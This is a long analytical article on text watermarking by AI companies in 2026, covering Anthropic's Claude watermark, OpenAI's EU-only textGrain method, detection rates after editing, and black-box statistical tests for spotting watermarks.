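Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot tell text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that a communications team's own press release could carry an AI signature even if the team used Claude only to tidy or translate it.

How likely that is depends on how many of the words Claude chose, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Claude's watermark is about as strong as OpenAI's appears to be. A 1,000-word text written entirely by Claude would then score about 8 standard deviations above unmarked text on average. If Claude chose only some of the words, the signal shrinks in proportion. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the results are:

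| What Claude did to a 1,000-word text | Share of words Claude chose | Average score, in standard deviations | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 1% |
| Corrected the grammar | 3% | 0.24 | 2% |
| Reworded a fifth of it | 20% | 1.6 | 23% |
| Rewrote half of it | 50% | 4 | 95% |
| Wrote all of it | 100% | 8 | Almost 100% |

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement that light proofreading may leave too little to detect. They aren't Anthropic's own, though, and the real ones will vary with the text.

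Translation belongs near the bottom of the table. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. The signal is probably somewhat weaker than in free writing because the original determines much of the wording.

Code usually carries less of the mark than prose, but a long program with many comments could still be detectable.

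According to the analysis from the United Nations University (UNU), Anthropic explains in its help pages that a mark doesn't prove authorship, but a professor or hiring manager may never read those pages before acting on a result.

### Complaints about quality, privacy and false accusations

Many users didn't believe that the watermark leaves Claude's writing unharmed. According to the software agency NineTwoThree, the top-voted comments in a Reddit thread called this claim a "flat-out lie". Information Age reported fears that the watermark might alter legal contracts or medical records.

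Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cited Google's comparison of ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini answers. Google's evidence is good, but it concerns other models. Anthropic has not published the size or results of its own tests, or its production settings, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

The fear about contracts is probably mistaken. Even without a watermark, the same request can produce different wording each time, and a correct implementation of Google's unbiased method doesn't make unsuitable words more likely.

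Anthropic extended the watermark to older models late, which gave outsiders a chance to check whether it made the models' answers worse. In mid-November, Anthropic did not list Opus 4.5 among the models that mark their text, but by early December it did. A developer who had saved the model's answers to a large set of questions before the change could ask the same questions again and compare. The comparison wouldn't isolate the watermark's effect, because Anthropic may have changed other things in those weeks, but it should reveal a large drop in quality.

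Anthropic's assurance that the mark doesn't identify users, even if true, addresses only part of people's privacy concerns. A client who finds Claude's mark in a freelancer's report already knows who the freelancer is, but learns from the mark that the freelancer used Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* noted that some customers admitted they didn't want clients or teachers who expected human work to detect AI text.

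People who never use Claude also had reason to worry, because the detector could wrongly flag their writing as Claude's. A Hacker News thread about the watermark centered on such false positives, according to NineTwoThree. Seer Interactive's *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content* reports that Alex Ramadan, who works at a marketing agency, feared the detector would flag brands for using Claude when they hadn't.

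Anthropic has not properly answered this complaint. It calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and explains at length that Claude may only have edited the text. This explanation helps people whose text Claude processed, but someone who never used Claude needs to know how often the detector flags unmarked text, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

A weaker objection came from the chief executive of WRITER, an AI developer, who claimed that the watermark effectively treats Claude's output as Anthropic's property. Anthropic denies that the mark changes ownership or users' rights under its terms, and Bergmann adds that the company couldn't legally claim ownership.

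By mid-September, tools advertised as removing the watermark were spreading on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but people without access to the detector could not directly confirm that the tools worked.

### Did customers leave?

Business Insider found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had canceled their paid Claude subscriptions over the watermark, and it interviewed four of them. Some showed cancellation confirmations, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026).

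One was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and was paying for a plan that starts at $100 a month. Villarroya used Claude mainly for coding, but also for research and revising text. According to 凤凰网科技, Villarroya worried that the mark would remain in original writing after Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling, corrected its citations or lightly summarized it. By Anthropic's account, the worry is justified for translation but mostly not for spelling checks.

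Dozens of posts are very few for a company that already had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Gizmodo noted that some people also cited an unrelated Wall Street Journal article, and that users regularly announce on X that they are canceling AI services.

Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement. It gave no numbers, and the statement covered less than a week. Some customers might have been waiting to cancel until their subscription came up for renewal, or until they saw whether the watermark caused problems.

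鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* (2026), a Taiwanese financial news report whose headline asks whether there was a wave of cancellations, gave an outside estimate of 5.2% for the growth of Claude Code's annualized revenue, down from more than 600% earlier in the year. The drop doesn't show a reaction to the news, because the data end on August 10, about when the news broke. No figures on cancellations in the following months appear to be public.

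From August until October, Claude had an announced text watermark and ChatGPT did not. In OpenAI's 2023 survey about a similar situation, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. If anything like 30% of Claude subscribers had quit, Anthropic could hardly have reported no increase in cancellations. But people can use Claude less without canceling, and only Anthropic has the usage data that would show whether they did.

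Writing for IBM, which also signed the EU's Code, Bergmann pointed out that Google had used the same technique in Gemini since 2024 with almost no controversy. Unlike Google, Anthropic announced a text detector along with the mark, which may explain much of the difference in reaction. Claude's many professional users may also have had more to lose if clients learned how they worked.

### Who may use the detector

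As of December, Anthropic offers the text detector to largely the same groups that the Code names, from regulators and police to schools and independent researchers, though the only civil society groups it mentions are those in the EU. Anthropic also offers it to "select enterprises" that have to check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the law. In mid-November, it wrote "enterprises", without "select".

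Everyone else has to wait for access to the test. A university can apply, but a student it accuses can't run the test themselves. A company that buys articles from freelancers may not qualify either, because it would be checking other people's text. The customers who canceled because they feared detection by clients were therefore worried about a test that most clients still can't run. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) made the same point about the general public in late November.

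Anthropic's tool *Check if a file was made with Claude* lets anyone look for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to images and some other files, but it does not check text. It runs in the browser, so the file never leaves the user's computer.

Neither Anthropic's help page nor its August explanation gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for text, and neither names the organizations Anthropic has approved. As of early December, about three months after the detector opened, none of those organizations appears to have published test results.

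### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's statements differ in how much access a third party needs to verify them:

| Statement | What a third party needs |
|---|---|
| The text contains no hidden characters | Any Claude reply |
| Watermarking does not raise the price | The public price list |
| Supported files carry signed metadata | The public file checker |
| The listed models and products mark their text | The text detector |
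| Longer passages give more reliable results | The text detector |
| Translations carry the mark, and code carries less of it | The text detector |
| The mark does not affect quality | The same model with the watermark switched off |
| The mark cannot identify a user | Information about how Anthropic assigns its keys |
| Cancellations did not increase | Anthropic's customer records |

An approved researcher could test the coverage claim with a manageable amount of work. Eighteen models are listed for Anthropic's own products and three cloud services, and a nineteenth, Opus 3, is listed only for Anthropic's products. If the researcher treats those products as one service, there are 73 combinations of model and service. Checking a hundred texts from each would take 7,300 checks.

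That test would also show how often the detector identifies marked text. To measure how often it wrongly flags human writing, the researcher would have to submit a large collection of text that people wrote before Claude existed. Anthropic may already have such results, because the Code requires signatories to test their detectors for errors. It could publish them without revealing its key.

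## OpenAI's watermark for Europe in October 2026

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start watermarking ChatGPT's text, about three years after its first text watermark was reportedly ready. OpenAI used a new method, textGrain, and made the watermark the default only in the European Union. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced watermarking by default worldwide.

### The plan and what had shipped by December

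Rijo describes a plan in three parts:

- ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent): OpenAI would mark eligible text for EU users on all plans, starting within weeks.
- The API: from October 5, customers in any country could turn the watermark on for some models. It stays off unless they do.
- The detector: approved researchers and expert organizations could apply from October 5, and OpenAI would decide case by case.

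OpenAI did not say which API models were included or what makes ChatGPT text "eligible". It was working with cloud companies to offer the watermark to customers who use its models through them.

OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania and first author of the textGrain technical report, gave another reason in an interview for China Science Daily's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), saying that an open detector would help people remove the mark.

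The API option and the detector applications opened on the day of the announcement. OpenAI gave no date for the European default, and it is unclear whether all eligible users had it by December 2, when the EU's transition period ended. The timetable was lawful if ChatGPT and Codex count as existing products even when OpenAI adds new models to them. Anthropic took a stricter approach and applied the August 2 date to each new model.

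OpenAI also promised to release the technology as open source and to add details to its technical report within weeks. The code was not public when researchers at Meta tested textGrain that month, so they wrote their own version (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2026, *TextSeal2*). It is unclear whether OpenAI had kept either promise by early December.

### How textGrain tilts the choice of words

Li's senior co-author was Weijie Su, a statistician who joined OpenAI in 2026 on leave from the same university. Su and Li had spent several years studying how best to detect text watermarked with the Gumbel method, according to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. They knew the method's main drawback, which is that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt when the key is fixed. textGrain avoids this by using the key to influence the choice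 of each word without determining it.

Li gave China Science Daily a simplified example. A model is finishing the sentence "The weather today is very ...", and it gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of all possible keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, both words keep their 50% chance, so the watermark is unbiased. The Gumbel method is also unbiased, but with that method each key would make one of the two words certain.

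The milder tilt leaves a weaker signal. Suppose a text contains 200 such choices, and the detector counts how often the text uses the word the key favored. Unmarked text should match about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 7.07. With a 70/30 tilt, marked text should match about 140 times, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the unmarked average. If the key determined every choice, all 200 would match, which is 14.1 standard deviations above it.

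OpenAI controls this trade-off with an "entropy budget", β, which is the largest share of the model's entropy, or freedom of choice, that the key may remove on average. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 0.69 in natural units and a 70/30 choice has 0.61, so the keys in Li's example remove 12% of the entropy. At β = 0 there is no watermark. As β rises, the signal gets stronger and repeated answers become more alike.

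A real model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and adjusting every one of them separately would be too slow. textGrain therefore works with groups of tokens. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary at random into blocks. A block's probability is the sum of its tokens' probabilities.
2. It fills a table with random scores, also derived from the key. The table has one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
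3. It works out a set of block probabilities for each column, moving probability toward the blocks that score well there. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep its original probability, and the total shift must stay within the budget.
4. It uses the key to select one column.
5. It draws a block at random according to that column's probabilities, and then a token from within the block.

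Step 3 is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Let π(b, j) be the joint probability of block b and column j, and let G(b, j) be the score in that cell. The software searches for the π that maximizes the sum of π(b, j) × G(b, j), while keeping the entropy that the key removes at or below β times the entropy of the model's own probabilities.

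The technical report works through the sentence "The morning was ...", with six possible next words in three blocks, as 机器之心 retells it. In the column that the key selects, the first block falls from 40% to 4%, the second rises from 35% to 69%, and the third goes from 25% to 27%. The words within each block keep their relative chances, which gives these probabilities:

| Word | Block | Model's probability | Probability after the tilt |
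|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 1 | 30% | 3% |
| calm | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| cold | 2 | 25% | 49% |
| sunny | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| mild | 3 | 15% | 16% |
| bright | 3 | 10% | 11% |

In the example, the software draws "cold". The key lowers the chance of "warm", originally the model's most likely word, to 3% here, but will raise it just as strongly in other places. This tilt reduces the entropy by about a fifth, from 1.68 to 1.36. The budget applies to the average over keys, so the loss at a single word can be larger or smaller than β allows.

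To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the blocks, scores and selected column for every token. It looks up the score of the block that contains the token actually used and converts it to a number r between 0 and 1. It then adds up −ln(1 − r) over all the tokens, as the Gumbel detector does. Marked text tends to have a high total.

### OpenAI's detection figures

OpenAI published detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports those for unedited psychology text, and China Science Daily adds the results after editing:

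| Text | Length | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, unedited | 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, unedited | 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
| Editing test, before any changes | 400 tokens | 92% |
| Editing test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 400 tokens | 66% |
| Editing test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 400 tokens | 17% |

For mathematics, OpenAI wrote only that detection was "substantially lower", because the model has less freedom in its choice of words.

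The 17% detection rate should be compared with the 92% for texts of the same length, not the 80% for shorter passages. To lower detection to 17%, someone would have to replace about 75 words of a 300-word text, which is tedious by hand but easy for another chatbot. A third of the marked texts go undetected after only 30 replacements.

As with Aaronson's scheme, changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few. If the scores follow a bell curve, the fall from 92% to 66% means about 73% of the signal survived, and the fall to 17% means about 37% did. A detector that reads runs of three tokens would still have 73% and 42% of its runs intact after those edits, and one that reads runs of four would have 66% and 32%. OpenAI's results are close to that range.

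OpenAI set the detector's threshold to produce the 1% false positive rate in theory, but the rate measured on human writing could differ. For their own tests, Sander and colleagues instead set each threshold by running the detectors on 10,000 unmarked answers under ten different keys.

OpenAI also tested whether the watermark makes answers worse. According to China Science Daily, the company's Astra model showed no meaningful loss on a range of standard benchmarks with the watermark on.

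### Harder to detect after editing

That October, two other statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania published the first theoretical study of detecting textGrain's watermark in edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that some edited texts would still be detectable with a Gumbel watermark but not with textGrain's. They leave the detailed proofs for a longer version.

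Their result concerns how long a text must be before any detector, however clever, can tell it from unmarked text. This depends on two quantities. One is ε, the share of tokens whose link to the key has survived editing. The other is Δ, the probability that the model gives to everything except its favorite next token, so a low Δ means predictable text. Leaving out constants and slowly changing factors, the required length grows as follows:

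- Gumbel method: 1 / (ε² × Δ)
- textGrain: 1 / (ε² × Δ²)

In free writing, if editing halves the share of surviving tokens, both methods need four times as much text. Predictable text affects textGrain more. If Δ drops from 20% to 2%, the Gumbel method needs about ten times as much text and textGrain about a hundred times as much. An edited news summary full of names and dates is therefore harder to detect with textGrain than an edited short story.

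Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's loss of detectability to its limited number of columns, which makes the scores too coarse to record a rare event clearly. When a model picks a word that had a 1% chance, a Gumbel watermark produces one extremely high score as evidence. With only a few columns, no score can stand out that much. The entropy budget deliberately weakens the key's influence, but it doesn't explain the loss, because their randomized version of the Gumbel method removes the same amount of entropy and is still detectable where textGrain is not.

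The loss may be smaller in practice than in theory, for two reasons. First, OpenAI could use more columns. By the paper's formula, extra columns help until there are about 1/Δ of them. Sander and colleagues used 256 in their version, which would be enough except where the model gives one word a probability above about 99.6%. OpenAI may use a different number.

Second, the Gumbel method's advantage depends on a better detector than the usual one, which adds up the scores. By the formulas above, the usual detector does no better on Gumbel text than on textGrain text, because adding dilutes a few very high scores among many ordinary ones. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector that counts how many scores are in the top half, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on, and looks for the excess least likely to be chance. It uses the same key and scores, so OpenAI could adopt it without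 changing the watermark, and it would also work on text that ChatGPT has already written.

### How textGrain compares with rival watermarks

OpenAI wrote that textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including Google's SynthID-Text. It gave no figures for that comparison, but Meta's do support it in part. Sander and colleagues adjusted each watermark so that repeated answers were equally varied, and then measured detection on 200-token answers from an open model, with false positives at 0.1%:

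| Method | Ordinary generation | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain with OpenAI's own recipe for speculative decoding | Not applicable | 84%, at some cost in speed |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding, also called speculative sampling, speeds up text generation by using drafts from a small model. textGrain describes a way to preserve most of the watermark during speculative decoding, but the large model then accepts fewer drafts, and each round yields 5% fewer tokens. A company with as many users as OpenAI would notice that slowdown.

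The table also shows that detection rates depend heavily on the test. Meta's version of textGrain caught 89% of 200-token answers, while OpenAI reports 80% at a false positive rate ten times higher. Meta used a fairly small open model and a temperature of 1, which probably left more freedom in word choice, and its textGrain settings may not match OpenAI's.

Results on code matter for Codex. On a standard set of short programming problems, textGrain's mark was detectable in 46% of 256-token answers and SynthID-Text's in 50%. Detection was harder still in competition mathematics, where even with 2,048 tokens of working (roughly 1,500 words), the detector found textGrain's mark in only 38% of answers under OpenAI's recipe. The rates for the other older methods were lower, at 7% to 22%.

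Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, also ranks textGrain behind the company's own new watermark. Mistral says its watermark is detectable in 91% to 95% of 256-token answers with a false positive target of 0.1%. Meta and Mistral both compared a rival's method with one they had just designed, so small differences in their favor are weak evidence that their methods are better. Neither result suggests that textGrain is a poor watermark by current standards.

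### How the figures compare with OpenAI's claims in 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI called its unreleased watermark "highly accurate". In October 2026 it wrote that views on the benefits of text watermarks were still developing, and warned that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

Given the new figures, the leaked claim of 99.9% effectiveness looks plausible only for fairly long texts. The estimate of about 570 words, based only on the 200-token result, now looks too low. If every text carried the same signal per word, doubling the length should have raised detection from 80% to about 98%, but OpenAI measured 95%, so some texts evidently carry less signal than others. Extending the slower measured trend gives roughly 1,200 words, which is within the length of a college essay but much longer than most emails and homework answers.

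OpenAI's 2024 claim about editing is less well supported. The company said, without giving numbers, that the watermark held up against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". Swapping one word in ten makes the watermark undetectable in a third of texts, which doesn't fit that description well.

The earlier claims may still have been true, because the two watermarks are probably different. Aaronson's prototype used the Gumbel method, which leaves a stronger signal than textGrain. OpenAI may also have tested longer texts or lighter edits in 2024. But readers who had only the earlier description, "highly accurate", could not have predicted a result like 17%, which is a good reason to publish figures with their test conditions.

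### Why only Europe?

In August 2026, Information Age reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to watermark text worldwide. By October, OpenAI had chosen a regional approach instead. It wrote that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that this gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

Fear of losing users, which OpenAI's own 2023 survey had encouraged, would explain why the company marked text only where the law required it and let business customers decide for themselves. OpenAI had also just seen Claude users complain loudly about a worldwide watermark that they couldn't turn off.

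The problem with this explanation is that the survey asked about a rival without a watermark. By October, Google and Anthropic were both marking text around the world, so OpenAI had less to lose from a worldwide default than at any time since 2023. It might still attract people who dislike the marks on Claude and Gemini by offering them unmarked text outside the EU, but it has not given this as a reason.

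OpenAI's stated reason, caution about an immature technology, explains the restricted detector better than the regional default. Turning the watermark off in America does not prevent false positives, and it makes a flag there less trustworthy because a smaller share of the texts people check will be marked. Caution does explain the regional default if OpenAI worried about undiscovered effects on its answers, since any fault would reach fewer people.

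The extra computation may have played a part. Sander and colleagues found that textGrain's calculations added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their version and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down one. That is small for one reply but adds up over all of ChatGPT's traffic. However, Google's and Anthropic's watermarks also require extra computation or lose some signal, and both companies mark text worldwide.

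OpenAI can apply a regional default in ChatGPT and Codex because it runs those services and deals with their users directly. It usually can't tell where the users of an API customer's product live, and Anthropic cited this same problem when it chose to mark everything. OpenAI solved it by leaving the choice to the API customer, which must in any case mark the output of a product it offers in the EU under its own name. Anthropic could have done the same, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain its worldwide rule.

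Commercial caution therefore seems the most likely main reason for OpenAI's choice, though the evidence is circumstantial. The choice does show that OpenAI did not think the watermark's benefits justified making it the default where no law required it.

The regional default also makes the watermark less useful inside Europe, because people there receive text written elsewhere. If a publisher in Berlin receives 300-word submissions written with ChatGPT, and half come from outside the EU and carry no watermark, a detector that catches 95% of the marked ones will find fewer than half of the total. Failing to find a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a text was written without ChatGPT, even when nobody has edited it.

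However, the regional default lets OpenAI compare usage between countries, a comparison it lacked in 2023. If European use doesn't fall and OpenAI still keeps the watermark off elsewhere, fear of losing users will become a weaker explanation for that choice. Extending the default to countries that don't require it would support OpenAI's claim that it only wanted time to learn.

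## Testing for a watermark from the outside

An outsider without the key can't tell whether a particular essay carries a company's watermark. But they may be able to tell whether the company's model adds watermarks, by asking it thousands of nearly identical questions and looking for a pattern in the answers.

People can't detect a watermark just by reading the answers. For *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke gave visitors to a quiz site three answers to each question, all from the same open model and one marked with SynthID-Text. They could not pick out the marked answer, and a good watermark should be this hard to notice.

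### A toy test

Suppose a model has to end a sentence with either "warm" or "cold" and has no preference between them. A tester sends the same prompt 400 times. An unmarked model should choose "warm" about 200 times, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. If a watermark's key raises the probability of "warm" to 70% in this context, as in Li's example of textGrain, the tester will count about 280. That is 20 points, or 8 standard errors, above an even split, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

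The tester still couldn't conclude that the model has a watermark, because an unmarked model may simply prefer "warm". To separate the two explanations, the tester can use the fact that the key's tilt depends only on the last few tokens before the choice. The tester therefore varies those tokens and the opening of the sentence separately. Digits work well as the last tokens because they have nothing to do with the weather. These invented figures show the share of answers with "warm":

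| Just before the choice | Marked model, opening A | Marked model, opening B | Unmarked model, opening A | Unmarked model, opening B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 3 3 | 71% | 69% | 70% | 64% |
| 5 5 5 5 | 30% | 28% | 71% | 66% |
| 8 8 8 8 | 68% | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 9 9 9 9 | 31% | 30% | 70% | 65% |

The unmarked model chooses "warm" most often whatever the digits are. The marked model's most common choice changes with the digits but stays the same when only the opening changes. Suppose a tester tries 20 strings of digits with two openings each. If each string produces the same most common word with both openings, and those words split about evenly across the strings, coincidence is a very poor explanation, because 20 coin tosses match another 20 only about once in a million tries. The test takes 400 answers for each of the 40 combinations, or 16,000 in total.

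The test's weak point is its assumption that the digits don't affect an unmarked model's word choice. An unmarked model could prefer "warm" after a row of eights, whatever the opening, and that would look the same as a bias produced by a watermark key. The best way to rule this out is to run the same test on the same model without the watermark.

### Three tests for three kinds of watermark

Gloaguen and three colleagues at ETH Zurich developed this idea into black-box tests in 2024, one for each of three families of watermark. The tester can only send prompts and read the replies, without setting the temperature or seeing any probabilities.

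The test for the green-list family asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits. It uses ten openings with different verbs and nine digits, and collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. The software then does the following:

1. It estimates how strongly the model favors one particular fruit in each combination.
2. It flags the combinations where that preference is unusually strong or weak.
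3. For each digit, it counts how many openings it flagged in the same direction.
4. It takes the gap between the digit with the highest count and the digit with the lowest.

A watermark concentrates the flags under certain digits, which makes the gap large. The software shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times and measures the gap each time to estimate what gap to expect by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, and a small p-value is evidence of a watermark.

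The second test checks for repeated answers. Some watermarks use a fixed list of key numbers and start each answer at a random place in the list. The same prompt with the same starting place always gives the same answer, so a list of 256 numbers allows at most 256 different answers to any one prompt. The tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and collects answers of 50 tokens each. An unmarked model should write 1,000 different answers. A watermarked model should write only about 251 if the list has 256 starting places, or about 791 if it has 2,048.

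The third test is for watermarks that keep a record, or cache, of the contexts they have already used and switch off when one repeats. The tester asks the model to repeat a long random string and then pick one of two fruits. After the first query, the string is in the cache, so the next 75 answers are unmarked and show the model's natural preference. These answers serve as the control, so the tester doesn't need a separate unmarked model. The tester then collects another 75 answers, clearing the cache before each one by waiting or changing accounts. If the two sets differ by more than chance allows, the model has a watermark.

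All three are cheap. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated these costs at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices of November 2024:

| Test | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 8,100 (with nine openings instead of ten) | $2.43 |
| Lack of variety | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Cache | 150 | $0.10 |

### How often the tests are wrong

The researchers tried the tests on seven open models, with and without watermarks, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detection. In the median run, no test detected a watermark that wasn't there.

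That threshold allows each test a false alarm in 5% of runs. Someone who runs all three tests on an unmarked model therefore has up to a 14% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). The detection rates that Gloaguen and colleagues report don't correct for this. An ordinary product feature could also cause a false alarm. A service that stored its answers to common prompts and reused them would fail the variety test even without a watermark.

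How often the tests missed a watermark depended heavily on the model and the watermark's settings. The green-list test caught most of the watermarks in its family in every run. But on Meta's Llama 2 13B, it caught one weak green-list watermark in only 54% of runs, and the cache test caught one of its targets in 56%. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, those rates fell to 10% and 12%. On Qwen2, the green-list test missed two of eight watermarks in every run.

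The published figures for Yi 1.5, another open model, can't all be right. For three watermarks, they show a detection in every run at the strict threshold and in none at the looser one, which is impossible. The median p-values support detection in every run.

### GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini in 2024

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through their APIs. None of the nine p-values was below 0.05. The lowest was 0.135, from the cache test on Claude 3, which is not unusual among nine tests. For the cache test, the researchers had to guess that all users shared one cache and that it cleared after 1,000 seconds.

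None of the three companies had announced a watermark for its API, so the tests probably ran on unmarked services. The tests produced no false positives there, but the results don't show that the tests can detect a watermark in a commercial product.

In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev reported in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that they had found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which was again consistent with Google's statements. They did not test the Gemini app, where the watermark was supposed to be, because the app was unsuited to thousands of similar prompts. Instead, they added SynthID-Text to a model on their own computers, and the green-list test detected it consistently.

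The success makes sense, because SynthID-Text tilts near-even choices much more than the toy test's 70/30 split. If two words start at 50% each, the formula for its tournament shows that 30 rounds would reduce the losing word's probability to less than 10% on average.

The Gemini API is now a better target for testing, if Google's corrected forum reply is right. A single response can't show developers whether the text is watermarked, but responses to several thousand prompts might.

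### Production features that could defeat a test

SynthID-Text has a safeguard for repeated phrases that can spoil the test. If the row of digits is longer than the run of tokens the watermark reads, the same run comes up twice and the watermark switches off. The tester therefore has to find the exact length of that run first. One way is to put a different digit in front of the row and vary it. Once the row fills the whole run, changing the extra digit no longer affects the answers. This step took about 5,000 more queries in the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues. It would be necessary for testing Claude, because Anthropic hasn't published its settings.

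A company could also make the safeguard remember contexts from earlier answers, not just the current one. Jovanović and colleagues expect this to make the test harder, but it may also weaken the watermark and require more computation.

Using several keys would also hide the tilt. Suppose the software picks a key at random for each answer, and each key tilts the choice 70/30 in its own direction. The tester sees only the average. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected green-list watermarks with three keys. With 100 keys, however, the typical tilt would shrink from 20 points to 20/√100 = 2 points, less than the standard error for 400 answers. The tester would need 40,000 answers per context to see it as clearly as before. The company's detector would also have to try 100 keys on every text. Giving each customer one key would not hide the tilt, because a tester with one account would always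 get answers made with the same key.

Switching the watermark off now and then is a less effective way to defeat these tests. The green-list test still worked when the model left every second answer unmarked, but the variety test was easier to defeat. With a list of 2,048 key numbers, it failed once the software ignored the key for 5% of tokens.

Newer products may cause problems that the 2024 experiments didn't cover. A model that reasons before it answers may choose the fruit in its hidden reasoning and then copy it into the reply, where the digits no longer influence the choice. The fruit test also relies on very short replies, which a company might leave unmarked because the EU's Code exempts texts under 200 tokens. A company could also recognize the test prompts and treat them differently.

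A company might also block thousands of near-identical prompts for security reasons. Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to forge a model's watermark from its answers. With 30,000 marked answers, 4% of their attempts to forge SynthID-Text were well written and fooled the detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 90,000, the share rose to 15%. Older green-list watermarks were much easier to forge, with a success rate over 80%.

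### Testing Claude in 2026

John Wang published an analysis of Claude on August 12, 2026, and considered a watermark like SynthID very likely. Two days later, Anthropic published an explanation that proved Wang right about the method. But that doesn't show anyone had detected a watermark, because it was unclear whether any Claude model then on sale had one. Wang expected to be more confident once it was known whether all the models were marked.

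A good test needs at least one model known to be marked and one known to be unmarked. Desyatirikov relied on Anthropic's statements to tell them apart, which is reasonable. If the pattern appears only in the models Anthropic lists as marked, the result supports the list. But if no model shows a pattern, the tester can't tell whether the list is wrong or the test is too weak.

Even that control is now scarce. Anthropic marks text worldwide, so a tester can't use another region for comparison, and its list of marked models now includes older ones. The best remaining control would be fruit-test answers that someone saved from one of those older models before Anthropic began marking its text.

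### Comparing ChatGPT inside and outside the EU

Because OpenAI's default varies by region, a tester could put the same questions to ChatGPT from accounts in Germany, Spain and the United States and compare the answers. The watermark is unbiased, so a word like "warm" should be about equally common in all three countries when averaged over many contexts. The tester would therefore have to look for agreement on individual questions.

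Suppose two American accounts, a German account and a Spanish account each answer the same 1,000 questions once, and each question has two equally likely answers without a watermark. If the American accounts are unmarked, they should agree on about 500 questions. If a watermark in Europe uses the same key to tilt every choice 70/30, the German and Spanish accounts should agree on about 580, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The difference of 80 is about 3.6 standard errors. Sending the 4,000 prompts through a chat app is tedious but possible.

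OpenAI might also use a different model version or different hidden instructions in Europe, and either could make the European answers agree more often without any watermark. A negative result would be hard to interpret too, because OpenAI promised to mark only "eligible" text, the rollout may not have reached the accounts, and a VPN might not make an American account count as European.

OpenAI's API provides a much better control, because customers can turn the watermark on themselves. A tester could send the same prompts to the same model, alternating between watermark on and watermark off. If the pattern appeared only with the watermark on, a quirk of the model could not explain it. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect watermarks without a key that assumes an auditor has such a switch.

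The switch also lets outsiders compare the quality of marked and unmarked answers, which they can't do for Claude or Gemini. So OpenAI's statement that the watermark causes no meaningful loss of quality is easier to check than Anthropic's, at least for the models that offer the switch.

An API test alone can't show that OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text for a user in Lyon. But if the company uses the same key and model in both services, a tester could learn from the API which word the key favors in each context, then look for those words in ChatGPT's responses in Europe. If the watermark raises the favored word's probability from 50% to 70%, 200 prompts should produce about 140 matches instead of 100, a difference of 5.7 standard errors. As a control, the tester could send the same 200 prompts from an American account. As of early December, no one appears to have published results from such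 a comparison.

### What a detected pattern leaves open

A positive result would show that one model's text, from one service and account, carried something like a keyed watermark during the days of the test. It would not show that the company marks text from its other products or for other customers.

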